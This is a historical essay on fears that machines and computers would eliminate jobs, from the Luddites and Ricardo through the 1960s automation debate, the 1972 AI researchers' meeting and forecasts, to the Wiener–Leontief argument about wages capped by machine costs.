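# The 1972 warnings that computers would eliminate jobs, and the longer history of fears of technological unemployment

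## What technological unemployment means, and the fears before 1970

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by labour-saving methods spreading faster than people find new uses for labour. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, but the worry is much older. Fear of losing work to machines played a part in the riots of English textile workers in 1811. Economists took up the question in the 1820s and again in the 1930s, and in the early 1960s it reached the US President and Congress. That dispute, over what people then called automation, had only just died down when new warnings about computers and jobs appeared in 1972.

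### Terms and measures

Displacement is the loss of a task or a job to a machine, whatever happens to the worker afterwards. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them. If a program adds up a bookkeeper's columns, the bookkeeper still has to chase customers who pay late. A displaced worker may move to other duties in the same firm, find a job elsewhere, retire, or stay out of work for years. Economists use "compensation" to mean the ways an economy creates work to offset displacement, such as lower prices, higher spending and new tasks. Technological unemployment lasts only when compensation is too slow or too weak to make up for the lost work.

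Gross job loss counts the jobs destroyed over a period, and net job loss subtracts the jobs created over the same period. A forecast that machines will destroy some millions of jobs can therefore be right about gross loss but wrong about net loss. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Congress had set up, counted 8.2 million American farmers and farm workers in 1947 and 4.8 million in 1964. Despite this loss of 3.4 million farm jobs, total employment in the country rose by 21.7 per cent between 1947 and 1965. Average unemployment also understates how many people are out of work at some point in a year. About 3.9 million Americans were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point that year, and between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently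 or indefinitely.

The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. It excludes people who are doing neither, so it can fall without anybody finding a job. In a town of 1,000 adults where 540 have jobs and 60 are looking for one, the rate is 60 out of 600, or 10 per cent. If 20 of the 60 give up looking, 40 jobseekers remain in a labour force of 580, and the rate drops to 6.9 per cent, although the same 540 people have jobs. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of a population who have a job, stays at 54 per cent. But that ratio also falls when more people retire or study for longer, so economists often restrict it to people aged 25 to 54.

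Neither figure measures pay. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is one measure related to pay. Recent writing on automation also relies on exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could do but does not forecast job loss.

### The Luddites, Ricardo and Keynes

The Luddites were skilled textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North, mostly between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, an online history of the knitting trade, reports that Luddites broke 63 knitting frames in the village of Arnold that month and more than 800 in all by 1812.

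*Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) explains that the Nottinghamshire stocking knitters objected to employers who used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, cut and sewn instead of knitted in one piece, and who hired workers without the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Hostility to machines in general played little part in their protest. Trade was also bad, because the government had barred commerce with Napoleonic France and its allies, and food was expensive. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a Nottingham magistrate's letter of February 1812, which says that a fifth of the frame workers in many places had no work before the attacks started. Some employers took advantage of this to offer work at lower rates, and the knitters targeted those employers first. By this account, unemployment came before the dispute over machines. The Yorkshire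 croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, were closer to the modern fear, because the new shearing frame did their own job with less skill.

The case for the machines was in print at the same time. In March 1812 someone signing himself "An Old Weaver" made an early version of the compensation argument in a Manchester handbill, which is also in the National Archives' collection. He argued that cheap thread makes cloth cheaper, so people buy more of it and both spinners and weavers get more work. He claimed that the two trades employed four times as many people as they had before machinery. He admitted that "here and there one man has less employment", but asked what right the few had to complain when nearly everybody gained.

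The government sent troops and made machine breaking punishable by death, and 17 men were hanged after a special court sat at York in January 1813, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Binfield adds that the movement weakened because the trade ban ended, some employers gave way on wages, and food prices eased. Its disappearance is therefore poor evidence of how the machines affected employment.

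David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, long held a view much like the Old Weaver's. He changed his mind in a chapter on machinery that he added in 1821 to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it, he first sets out his earlier opinion. If a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and buyers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. (Economists now describe this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The lower it is, the fewer workers a trade keeps after a machine lowers the price of its product.) But he had thought that the capital that had paid those workers would still exist, and that its owner would use it to hire people to make something else.

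Ricardo now wrote that he had been wrong to suppose that a country's gross income rose whenever its net income did. Gross income is everything the country produces, including what workers consume, and net income is the part left over for profits and rent. Employers install machines to raise or protect net income, but the number of workers a country can support depends on gross income. In Ricardo's example, a capitalist with £20,000 earns 10 per cent. In an ordinary year he spends £13,000 on wages, and his workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. Then for one year he has half of them build a machine instead, so the workforce produces only £7,500 of necessaries and a machine worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessaries, £5,500 remains for wages.

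| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly gross produce | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is as well off as before, but more than half of the wage fund is gone. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often hurt them agreed with correct economic principles and did not come from prejudice or error.

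This result depends on the capitalist taking the money for the machine out of the wage fund all at once. Ricardo conceded that in practice inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings, and that cheaper goods help capitalists to save more and so, in time, to hire again. He opposed any discouragement of machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. But he also described a case in which men lose work without any fall in output. A farmer who employs a hundred men may get a larger harvest by using the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead. Unless the extra income is large enough to employ the fifty men as well, some of them have no work.

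Keynes published his essay in *The Nation and Athenaeum* in October 1930, during the Depression. He thought the pessimism around him was badly mistaken. Technical efficiency, he argued, was rising faster than the economy could absorb the labour it released, and he called the result "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He suggested that within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He also predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years.

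Keynes based the fifteen-hour week on this second forecast. He thought growth could satisfy the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, but perhaps never the need to be ahead of the neighbours. Once the first kind of need was met, he expected people to prefer leisure to more goods. They would still want some work to be content, so society would share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. His forecast assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. He was predicting that people would choose to work less once they were rich, not that workers would look for jobs and find none. Hours have fallen much less than he expected; the American labour force still averaged about 2,000 hours a year in 1964.

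### The automation debate of the 1960s

After the Korean War ended in 1953, American unemployment rose gradually from about 3 per cent, and it was higher at the peak of each boom than at the peak before. In the same years, factories installed automatic controls and offices bought their first computers. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had been warning since the late 1940s about what such machines would do to workers. A group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) linked the rise in unemployment to the new machines in a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which it sent to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March.

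Twenty-six people signed the covering letter, and the printed version lists 34 names. They included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, Michael Harrington, who wrote *The Other America*, a book on poverty, and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. Bayard Rustin, who had organised the civil rights movement's March on Washington, also signed, as did Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of Students for a Democratic Society and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. Only a couple of the signers worked on computers or automation for a living. Myrdal noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

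The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and what the signers called cybernation, the combination of the computer with the automated self-regulating machine. Most of the text concerns cybernation, which the signers believed made almost unlimited output possible with less and less human labour. The problem was that nearly everyone relied on a job for the money to buy that output. People who lost their jobs fell back on minimal welfare payments and bought little, so firms produced less than they could and other workers lost their jobs in turn.

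As evidence, the Committee cited growth in output per hour of work of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. It said that a durable machine might now cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry with only about 200,000 "through its own efforts". The official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent, and the signers thought it left out the worst of the problem, the people who had given up hope of finding work. They estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs, against the 4 million in the official statistics.

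The point about hidden unemployment was a good one, and economists still make it. The productivity figures were weaker evidence of a revolution because they covered only three years, and those years followed a recession, when output per hour usually rises fast. The job figures also didn't separate the effect of machines from that of slow growth in spending, a distinction that became the main issue two years later.

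The signers asked for "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family, whether or not they worked, to replace the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief. They wanted the government to encourage cybernation but would have let it regulate the speed through licensing. For the transition, they proposed public works, cheap housing and a great expansion of teaching. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from that interim programme in a footnote. They expected machines to fill the new conventional jobs as well as the old ones, so creating more of them would not help for long. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) called the change "something completely new" rather than merely a continuation of the previous 150 years of industrial history.

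The White House replied courteously on 6 April that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Congress created it that August. Its fourteen members included the trade union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, and Thomas Watson of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them.

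The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress reported in February 1966. Its first chapter rejects an "extreme view", which it attributes to no one, that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2 per cent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 per cent a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the rate for the later period was only 2.5 per cent. The members agreed that growth had sped up, but not sharply. They did not expect a sharp increase soon, because a major discovery typically took about 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use and perhaps another five to matter much to the economy.

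The Commission reasoned that if workers produce more per hour and more people want jobs, the country must produce and sell more each year just to keep the unemployment rate steady. Output must grow by roughly the growth in productivity plus the growth in the labour force, minus the yearly fall in working hours. For the coming years the Commission put productivity growth at 2.8 per cent, labour force growth at 1.9 and the fall in hours at 0.3 or 0.4, so output had to grow by more than 4 per cent a year. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. Growth 0.4 of a percentage point higher in those years would have stopped unemployment from rising, and the Commission blamed "passive public policy" for the shortfall.

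This is the reasoning behind the report's best-known line, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Machines largely determine which workers lose their jobs, but how many people are unemployed, and for how long, depends mainly on total spending, which a government can raise. Economists call the opposite assumption, that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, the lump-of-labour fallacy.

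The Commission could come close to testing this. Congress cut taxes early in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4 per cent to about 4 per cent by the time the report was ready, although machines kept improving. The least educated gained most. In 1965 the unemployment rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. If machines had surpassed the abilities of unskilled workers, as the Ad Hoc Committee supposed, extra spending should have done little to help those workers. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers start with the applicants they like best and go further back only when they need more people.

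The Commission's members recognized that displacement did harm. Coal mining had lost 46 per cent of its jobs in seven years, and many people who left the farms had, in the members' words, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". They proposed 500,000 public service jobs for people no employer would hire, and asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance. This went some way towards the Ad Hoc Committee's position on income, but the members meant the allowance for families unable to provide for themselves and expected nearly everyone else to earn a living. Reuther and four colleagues complained that the report lacked urgency, while two businessmen on the Commission thought it gave technology too little credit.

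By then fewer people were following the debate. Spending on the Vietnam War added to the effect of the tax cut, and unemployment averaged less than 4 per cent in every year from 1966 to 1969. Discouraged workers dropping out of the count cannot explain the early part of the fall in unemployment, because employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965, well above the average rise of the preceding years. The Ad Hoc Committee had argued that military and space spending was already holding unemployment down, and a boom partly due to war could not refute that. But unemployment began to fall in 1964, before the large build-up of American troops.

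*Automation and Job Loss* (2014), Conversable Economist's look back at the report, concludes that the line about jobs and work proved true for the 1960s, but that whether it will hold in the future is disputed. The Commission itself had claimed no more than that. Congress had asked it to look ten years ahead, and its members wrote that they could not know whether the computer was any more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power.

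## What was said about computers and jobs in 1972

By 1972 the boom that had quietened the automation debate was over. American unemployment averaged 5.6 per cent that year, up from less than 4 per cent in the late 1960s, and registered unemployment in Britain passed one million in January. Computer scientists, labour officials and a small group of artificial intelligence researchers all discussed what computers might do to society, but none made a famous prediction of mass unemployment. Most were more guarded than later retellings suggest, and the researchers who knew the machines best said little about jobs. The most definite figure linked to 1972 dates from 1962, when US Department of Labor officials estimated how many jobs technology would eliminate each year over the following decade.

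### Employment as one worry among several

Allan Borodin and Calvin Gotlieb, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, dealt with jobs most directly. Their article on computers and employment appeared in July 1972 in the monthly journal of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computing researchers. They treated the computer as part of the wider relation between technological change and employment. The most obvious effect, they wrote, is that higher productivity "can eliminate jobs". They presented this as a possibility and did not attach a number or date to it.

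They also pointed to effects that a count of jobs would miss. Technology changes workers' tasks, their workload and how they feel about their work, as well as the mix of occupations in the whole labour force. An insurance company might install a computer and dismiss nobody, yet turn its calculating clerks into typists who punch data onto cards.

Borodin and Gotlieb set out to present the arguments for different viewpoints, because studies often contradicted one another, even within a single discipline, and politics coloured the conclusions. The disagreement is evident in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1963), a bibliography of 307 publications, most of them from late 1961 to early 1963. Donald Michael, the sociologist who coined the word "cybernation", expected unemployment in most occupations and industries within 20 years.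 Malcolm Denise, drawing on the experience of the Ford Motor Company, blamed high unemployment on population growth and argued that automation created jobs. Phil Hirsch, in *The New Republic*, thought office machines had so far only slowed the growth of clerical employment, but he predicted that many clerks would end up out of work. The economist W. Allen Wallis saw no general unemployment from automation. He thought a worker who lost a job to a machine had the same problem as one whose product was no longer in demand.

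The International Labour Conference, the yearly assembly of governments, employers and trade unions held by the United Nations' labour agency, also put the subject on its agenda in 1972. It was the sixth item at the conference's 57th session in Geneva. *Labour and social implications of automation and other technological developments* (1972) was the International Labour Office's report on that item. Its title presents automation as one technological development among others, much as Borodin and Gotlieb had presented the computer.

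By then the warning about unemployment was familiar enough for a critic of computing to make fun of it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published an article on the computer's impact on society in *Science* on 12 May 1972. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history of how AI researchers of the 1970s saw their social responsibility, describes his complaint that "the typical essay" on computers ends with trust in the computer scientist to prevent any harm. In Weizenbaum's caricature, the essay begins with the good that computers have done, then usually mentions two dangers, the threat of large data banks to privacy and large-scale unemployment from industrial automation. Promises of technical remedies and a request for more research money follow.

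Weizenbaum didn't call the danger of unemployment imaginary, but he argued that the direct effects of a new technology matter far less than its side effects, as when the microscope, by revealing microorganisms, helped change people's ideas about disease and God. He also thought the mass media had greatly exaggerated what computers had done so far. Airline reservation systems, for example, served a small and mostly rich part of society. His own fears concerned military and government programs that had grown too large for anyone to understand, officials who used those programs to escape responsibility, and people who came to think of themselves as machines. His article is good evidence that people were predicting mass unemployment in 1972, but he did not predict it himself.

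### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. When he first planned a meeting on the social effects of his field, he listed possible threats in an outline of April 1971, which Powell quotes. They included "displacement from employment", damage to people's view of their own intellect, and military dangers. Michie put employment first but did not estimate how many jobs might be lost or how soon.

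Ten men met from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Besides Michie, they included John McCarthy of Stanford University, whose 1956 workshop had given artificial intelligence its name, and researchers from IBM, Xerox and Mitsubishi. Cordell Green, also of Stanford, wrote an outline of the discussion, and Powell reports the risks it described. People might lose freedom as machines took over decisions, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automatic networks that run cities might disregard human values. Megalomaniac politicians could use the machines, as could democratic governments that wanted better ways to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. The participants also feared cut-throat competition between countries, but unemployment is not among the risks Powell reports.

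Michie gave his own summary in *Nature* the following February. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) described how computer systems might develop from the industrial controls of the day into networks that ran a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. These services employ a large part of any city's workforce, but the danger he saw was to the residents, who might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested auditing computer programs, researching programs that could analyse other programs, and developing teaching programs for the people who used them.

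Michie was hopeful when he touched on work. Mechanised industry had made products uniform, and he thought intelligent machines in factories might bring back the variety of the craftsman's workshop. Hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writings. Computer-aided teaching would help older people as well as the young learn new skills. He did not connect this with people who had lost their jobs to machines, though it would matter to them.

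The choice of participants may help explain why employment dropped out. Only one of the ten, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came from outside the field, and Michie wanted him as a "lay assessor". William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers, but he didn't ask for an economist. Michie's reading list had a similar slant. It included Weizenbaum's article, but also two technical papers with nothing on social effects, and it omitted Norbert Wiener's 1960 paper on the moral and technical consequences of automation.

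McCarthy had set out his view of the economic effects two months earlier, in a letter from Stanford University to Michie dated 21 April 1972. He believed that programs could probably become more intelligent than humans in every way, but that this would require fundamental discoveries and might take five years or five hundred. He wrote that the developments already possible with existing knowledge were "not qualitatively different from other advances in productivity", and he expected them to have less social effect than computer terminals in people's homes.

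If McCarthy was right, near-term AI would affect employment much as earlier machines had, and people would disagree about it for the same reasons. He didn't discuss in his letter how human-level machines would affect jobs. He called their effect on human motivation the largest unknown, and he thought policy could wait until people knew more. He also doubted the meeting was worth holding, writing that "we may just waste each other's time."

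At the end the group signed a joint conclusion that computer science and automation were already having important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". They proposed no action. Powell argues that they were disingenuous in pleading that it was too early to speculate. Michie had given the participants a questionnaire about the future on the first day and again on the last, and together they had drawn up a detailed list of risks. They were evidently willing to speculate but unwilling to let the results limit their research.

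She offers two explanations. The first is that Michie's funding was at risk. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, was assessing British AI research for its public funders, and Michie knew before the meeting that the report would probably shift money from his work to more applied projects. The 1971 outline had listed only threats, but by the time of the meeting Michie had dropped the word "responsibility" from the title, and the agenda also covered benefits. The second explanation is the researchers' faith in their own work. McCarthy expected AI to show people the consequences of different policies far better than they could see them in 1972, so he thought it made sense to build the machines first and choose the policies afterwards.

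The change of agenda fits the first explanation, but it doesn't prove Michie's motive, and Powell leaves the question of how money and faith combined in each participant to further research. "Disingenuous" seems too strong for McCarthy. He had stated his doubts privately in April, and someone who thinks a technology may be five or five hundred years away can sincerely believe it is too early to plan for it. Neither explanation accounts for why employment in particular was dropped from the agenda, since the group kept several threats that sound worse than unemployment. The participants may have shared McCarthy's view that job displacement was an ordinary effect of rising productivity, and so not a special problem of their field.

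Michie tried to continue the discussion. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study that would call outside witnesses on educational and "socio-political" questions, which he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. Balfour warned him that the others showed little interest. Michie then planned a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai for 1974, then 1975, then 1976, but each time failed to find enough money and participants.

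### Two surveys of AI researchers

Michie's article also gives results from a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. According to Powell, this was the same questionnaire he had used at Villa Serbelloni. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, notes in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that it is unclear whether he ran the larger poll himself.

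The respondents estimated when a computer would show the intelligence of an adult human, when the field would produce "significant industrial spin-off", and when machine intelligence and brain research would each contribute to the other. They divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years for human-level intelligence. Most thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

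None of the poll questions that Michie reported was about jobs. The closest was about when industry would benefit from spin-offs, but a respondent could have expected useful products within five years without expecting them to cause any unemployment. The poll therefore does not show whether the experts of 1972 expected mass unemployment. Michie treated the answers as samples of subjective opinion and regretted that forecasters had no objective basis for predicting the field's social effects.

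The emphasis on first uses is easier to understand given what machines could do at the time. Stanford's robot could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch. At Edinburgh, programs packed simple objects onto a surface and stacked rings on pegs. But DENDRAL, a program that identifies chemicals from laboratory measurements, already outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compounds. Michie explained the contrast by saying that a lifetime of practice makes everyone the equivalent of a chess grandmaster at finding their way about and handling objects, so nobody notices how hard it is. He thought a trip to the tobacconist and back would be much harder for a machine than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon. The automation debate of the 1960s had mainly concerned factory workers and clerks, but on this evidence a program could take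 over a specialised part of a chemist's job before a machine could run a porter's errands.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) reported another survey of researchers in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. They asked about future applications of AI, and Powell quotes their description of a "strong mood of optimism". Michie later made their paper the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh.

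AI Impacts points out that a table in the paper by Firschein and colleagues appears to contain the same data as Michie's poll, so the two surveys are not fully independent evidence. Forecasts of applications, like estimates of exposure, are also not forecasts of job loss.

### The forecast of 200,000 lost jobs a year

The forecast for 1972 is best known from Seligman's (1965) retelling in *Automation and the Unions*, an article in the socialist magazine *Dissent*. He wrote that, two years earlier, Department of Labor officials had told a conference at Arden House, in New York State, that computer-driven technology would eliminate 200,000 manufacturing jobs a year by 1972. He linked the figure to Ewan Clague, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics.

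The source is almost certainly a chapter on employment that Clague and his colleague Leon Greenberg wrote for *Automation and Technological Change*, a 1962 book. The American Assembly, a Columbia University forum that met at Arden House, sponsored the book. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary, Clague and Greenberg estimated that technological "disemployment" would average 200,000 a year over the next decade. But their figure covers all industry outside farming, while Seligman's covers only manufacturing. Theirs also covers technological change in general, not just the computer, and assumes that the economy would grow faster than it had from 1953 to 1959.

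The estimate came from a study of production workers' jobs that disappeared as each unit of output required fewer hours of labour. These losses came to 200,000 jobs a year between 1953 and 1959, when the economy grew little, but at most 90,000 a year between 1947 and 1957, when it grew considerably. The periods overlap, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the National Commission's 1966 point about the importance of total spending.

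Seligman may have taken the word "manufacturing" from the estimate for the 1950s and applied it to the forecast. Commentary's essay *Automation and the State*, written in about 1964, gives the Bureau's figure for 1953 to 1959 as more than a million jobs in manufacturing alone, and 200,000 a year for six years makes 1.2 million. The wider coverage may also explain why Clague and Greenberg kept the figure at 200,000 although they expected faster growth.

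The statement failed as a forecast that factories would employ fewer people. A net loss of 200,000 jobs a year from 1962 would have removed about two million by 1972. Government payroll counts show that manufacturing instead gained roughly two million jobs over those ten years. Factory employment began rising well before the Vietnam War expanded. Robinson (1965), in *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a *Detroit Free Press* article, reported that factories had added more than a million production workers in three years. Manufacturing employment had fallen by nearly 300,000 in the three years before that.

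But Clague and Greenberg were estimating a gross loss. Suppose that better machines eliminated 200,000 factory jobs a year and rising sales created 400,000. Employment would grow by two million in ten years, which is about what happened, even though the gross estimate was exactly right. Employment totals therefore can't show whether the estimate was correct. To test it, an economist would have to work out how many people American firms would have needed in 1972 with the methods of 1962. Even that would be a guess, because goods made by the older methods would have cost more and fewer people would have bought them.

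Newspapers and campaigners often confused different kinds of gross job losses. Robinson explained that between 1.5 and 2 million American jobs disappeared every year for many reasons, such as firms going bankrupt or customers switching to another breakfast food. Over the same period, the economy created 2.5 to 3.5 million jobs a year. He also cited Labor Department economists who put manufacturing losses at 187,000 a year during the 1950s.

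| Jobs lost per year | What the figure covers | Period | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 90,000 | production workers, loss linked to technology | 1947–57 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 200,000 | production workers, loss linked to technology | 1953–59 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 200,000 | all industry outside farming, loss due to technology | decade after 1962 (forecast) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
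| 200,000 | manufacturing, loss due to computer-driven technology | to 1972 (retelling of the forecast) | Seligman |
| 187,000 | manufacturing | 1950–60 | Robinson |
| 1.5 to 2 million | all jobs that disappear, whatever the cause | about 1965 | Robinson |

Clague and Greenberg's forecast therefore amounted to little more than a tenth of the jobs that disappeared in an ordinary year. John Snyder, whose company, U.S. Industries, made automation equipment, said the effect was far larger, with machines replacing 40,000 workers a week, or about two million a year. According to Robinson, Snyder had no reliable figures to support this. Daniel Bell, the sociologist on the National Commission, told him that "nobody knows a damn thing about it".

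Seligman took an estimate of 40,000 jobs lost a week from gloomier observers and calculated that at this rate the American workforce would be gone by 1999. The calculation assumes that no jobs are created in the meantime. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he had himself predicted in 1962 that eight to ten million people would be unemployed by the end of the decade. The actual number in 1969 was below three million.

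The pessimists had a better argument about who got the new jobs. Commentary's essay agrees with the Ad Hoc Committee that private industry had produced few of the jobs added since 1957 on its own. It attributes 46 per cent of the growth to jobs in government and another 19 per cent to government purchases. On this view, laid-off factory workers seldom had the skills for the government jobs. Factory employment had grown by 1972, which weakens the argument for the country as a whole. But that growth would have done little for the Omaha packinghouse workers who lost their jobs when a meat plant mechanised, unless the new factory jobs were in Omaha and open to them.

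## The view that machines will leave too little paid work

Seligman and Snyder relied on weak figures, but the view behind their warnings does not depend on any one decade's figures. Its holders think machines will eventually do nearly everything employers now pay people to do, and that wages will then fall too low to live on or the jobs will disappear. Norbert Wiener made this argument in the 1940s, and the economist Wassily Leontief revived it around 1980. Since 2024 other economists have modeled it formally.

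### Slaves and horses

Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), described the computer as the central nervous system of an automatic factory. It would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and control motors. He called such machines "mechanical slaves" and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. A slave costs the owner only upkeep, so a free worker doing the same job can't ask for much more. The first industrial revolution had already devalued muscle, since no American labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might still find work, but a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

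Wiener repeated the comparison in an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers, who later sat on the National Commission. A year later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he answered the objection that computers were too expensive for factories. The largest cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but mainly because almost every one was a new design. He thought a smaller model for factory control, made in moderate numbers, might cost a few thousand. New instructions on tape would adapt the same machine to different work, in offices as well as on assembly lines. He made an exception for businesses too small or too varied to recover the cost, such as the corner grocery or garage.

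Wiener guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if another major war broke out. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He was less pessimistic in the revised edition, because he had since met business managers who took the danger seriously. But about fifteen years after *Cybernetics*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural", though American unemployment fell soon afterwards.

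Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in 1973 for studying how changes in one industry affect the others, warned in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) against treating high output per worker as a sign that workers are secure. Thirty years earlier, a million long-distance telephone calls had needed several thousand switchboard operators, and by 1979 they needed a few dozen. Calls per operator rose as the number of operators fell, and would become infinite when the last operator left. Similarly, the "productivity" of farm horses, measured as the harvest per working horse, rose steadily while tractors were replacing them.

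He developed the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. Engines had taken over physical effort, he argued, but wages rose because people were still needed to control the engines, which made their minds more valuable. Computers were now taking over the mental work, and Leontief thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions. He wrote that it was as invalid to say such a worker will necessarily find a job in another industry as to say the same of a horse. Lower wages can delay a worker's replacement by a computer, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the horse's replacement by the tractor, but only for a time, because machines keep improving and wages and rations can fall only so far.

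The history of horses shows how late displacement by machines can come. Walsh (2023) reports in *More than programming?* that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, six times as many as in 1840, although railways and the telegraph had already taken over carrying people and messages between cities. An observer in 1900 could have concluded that new technology creates work for horses. By 1960 the number had fallen by roughly 86 per cent, to about three million.

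Leontief had a similar explanation for the job growth of his own day. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services, and he thought this shift was adding service jobs faster than computers removed jobs. The shift would have to slow once services made up most of the economy, and computers would then remove jobs faster than services added them. This is a serious reply to critics who cite rising employment, but it includes no date for the slowdown, so no employment figure so far could prove him wrong.

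Leontief wanted to share out the remaining work rather than stop the machines. Americans had absorbed earlier displacement by choosing shorter hours, and the manufacturing week fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, but then it stopped falling. He proposed shorter weeks and earlier retirement, with public transfers to make up the lost pay. Raising hourly wages instead would only give employers another reason to buy machines.

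Nils Nilsson, an artificial intelligence researcher at SRI International in California, shared Wiener's forecast about work but thought that poverty need not follow. In "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income", a 1984 article in *AI Magazine*, he argued that AI would greatly reduce the need for human toil and that people should welcome this. He thought most people would rather do something else with their time than their present jobs, and feared losing those jobs largely because they depended on them for income. His remedy was to distribute income in another way.

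### How the cost of a machine limits a wage

The argument that Wiener and Leontief made runs as follows:

1. Machines come to do every task that employers now pay people to do.
2. When new tasks appear, machines can do those too.
3. No employer pays a person more for a task than a machine would cost for the same result.
4. So the cost of the machine caps the wage in every job, and the cap falls as machines get cheaper.

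The claim about new tasks needs the most defence, because economists usually expect new tasks to replace lost work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old mental operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot was a new occupation in the 2020s, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can already do each of these can do the new job as soon as it exists.

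Suppose a machine does an hour of a clerk's work for $2. No employer who can use the machine will pay a clerk more than $2 for that hour, however well the clerk works or however much the job paid before. If the machine's cost drops to $1, so does the most the clerk can earn. The $2 must include all costs, such as power, repairs, supervision and a share of the purchase price. It must also be based on the price at which employers can actually get the machine. While machines are scarce, firms bid up their price, which leaves room for higher wages.

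A clerk can also change jobs. If a machine costs $2 an hour for filing but $15 for cleaning stairwells, the clerk can earn more as a cleaner. But $15 is only the upper limit on a cleaner's pay, and if thousands of clerks make the same switch, competition may push pay far below it.

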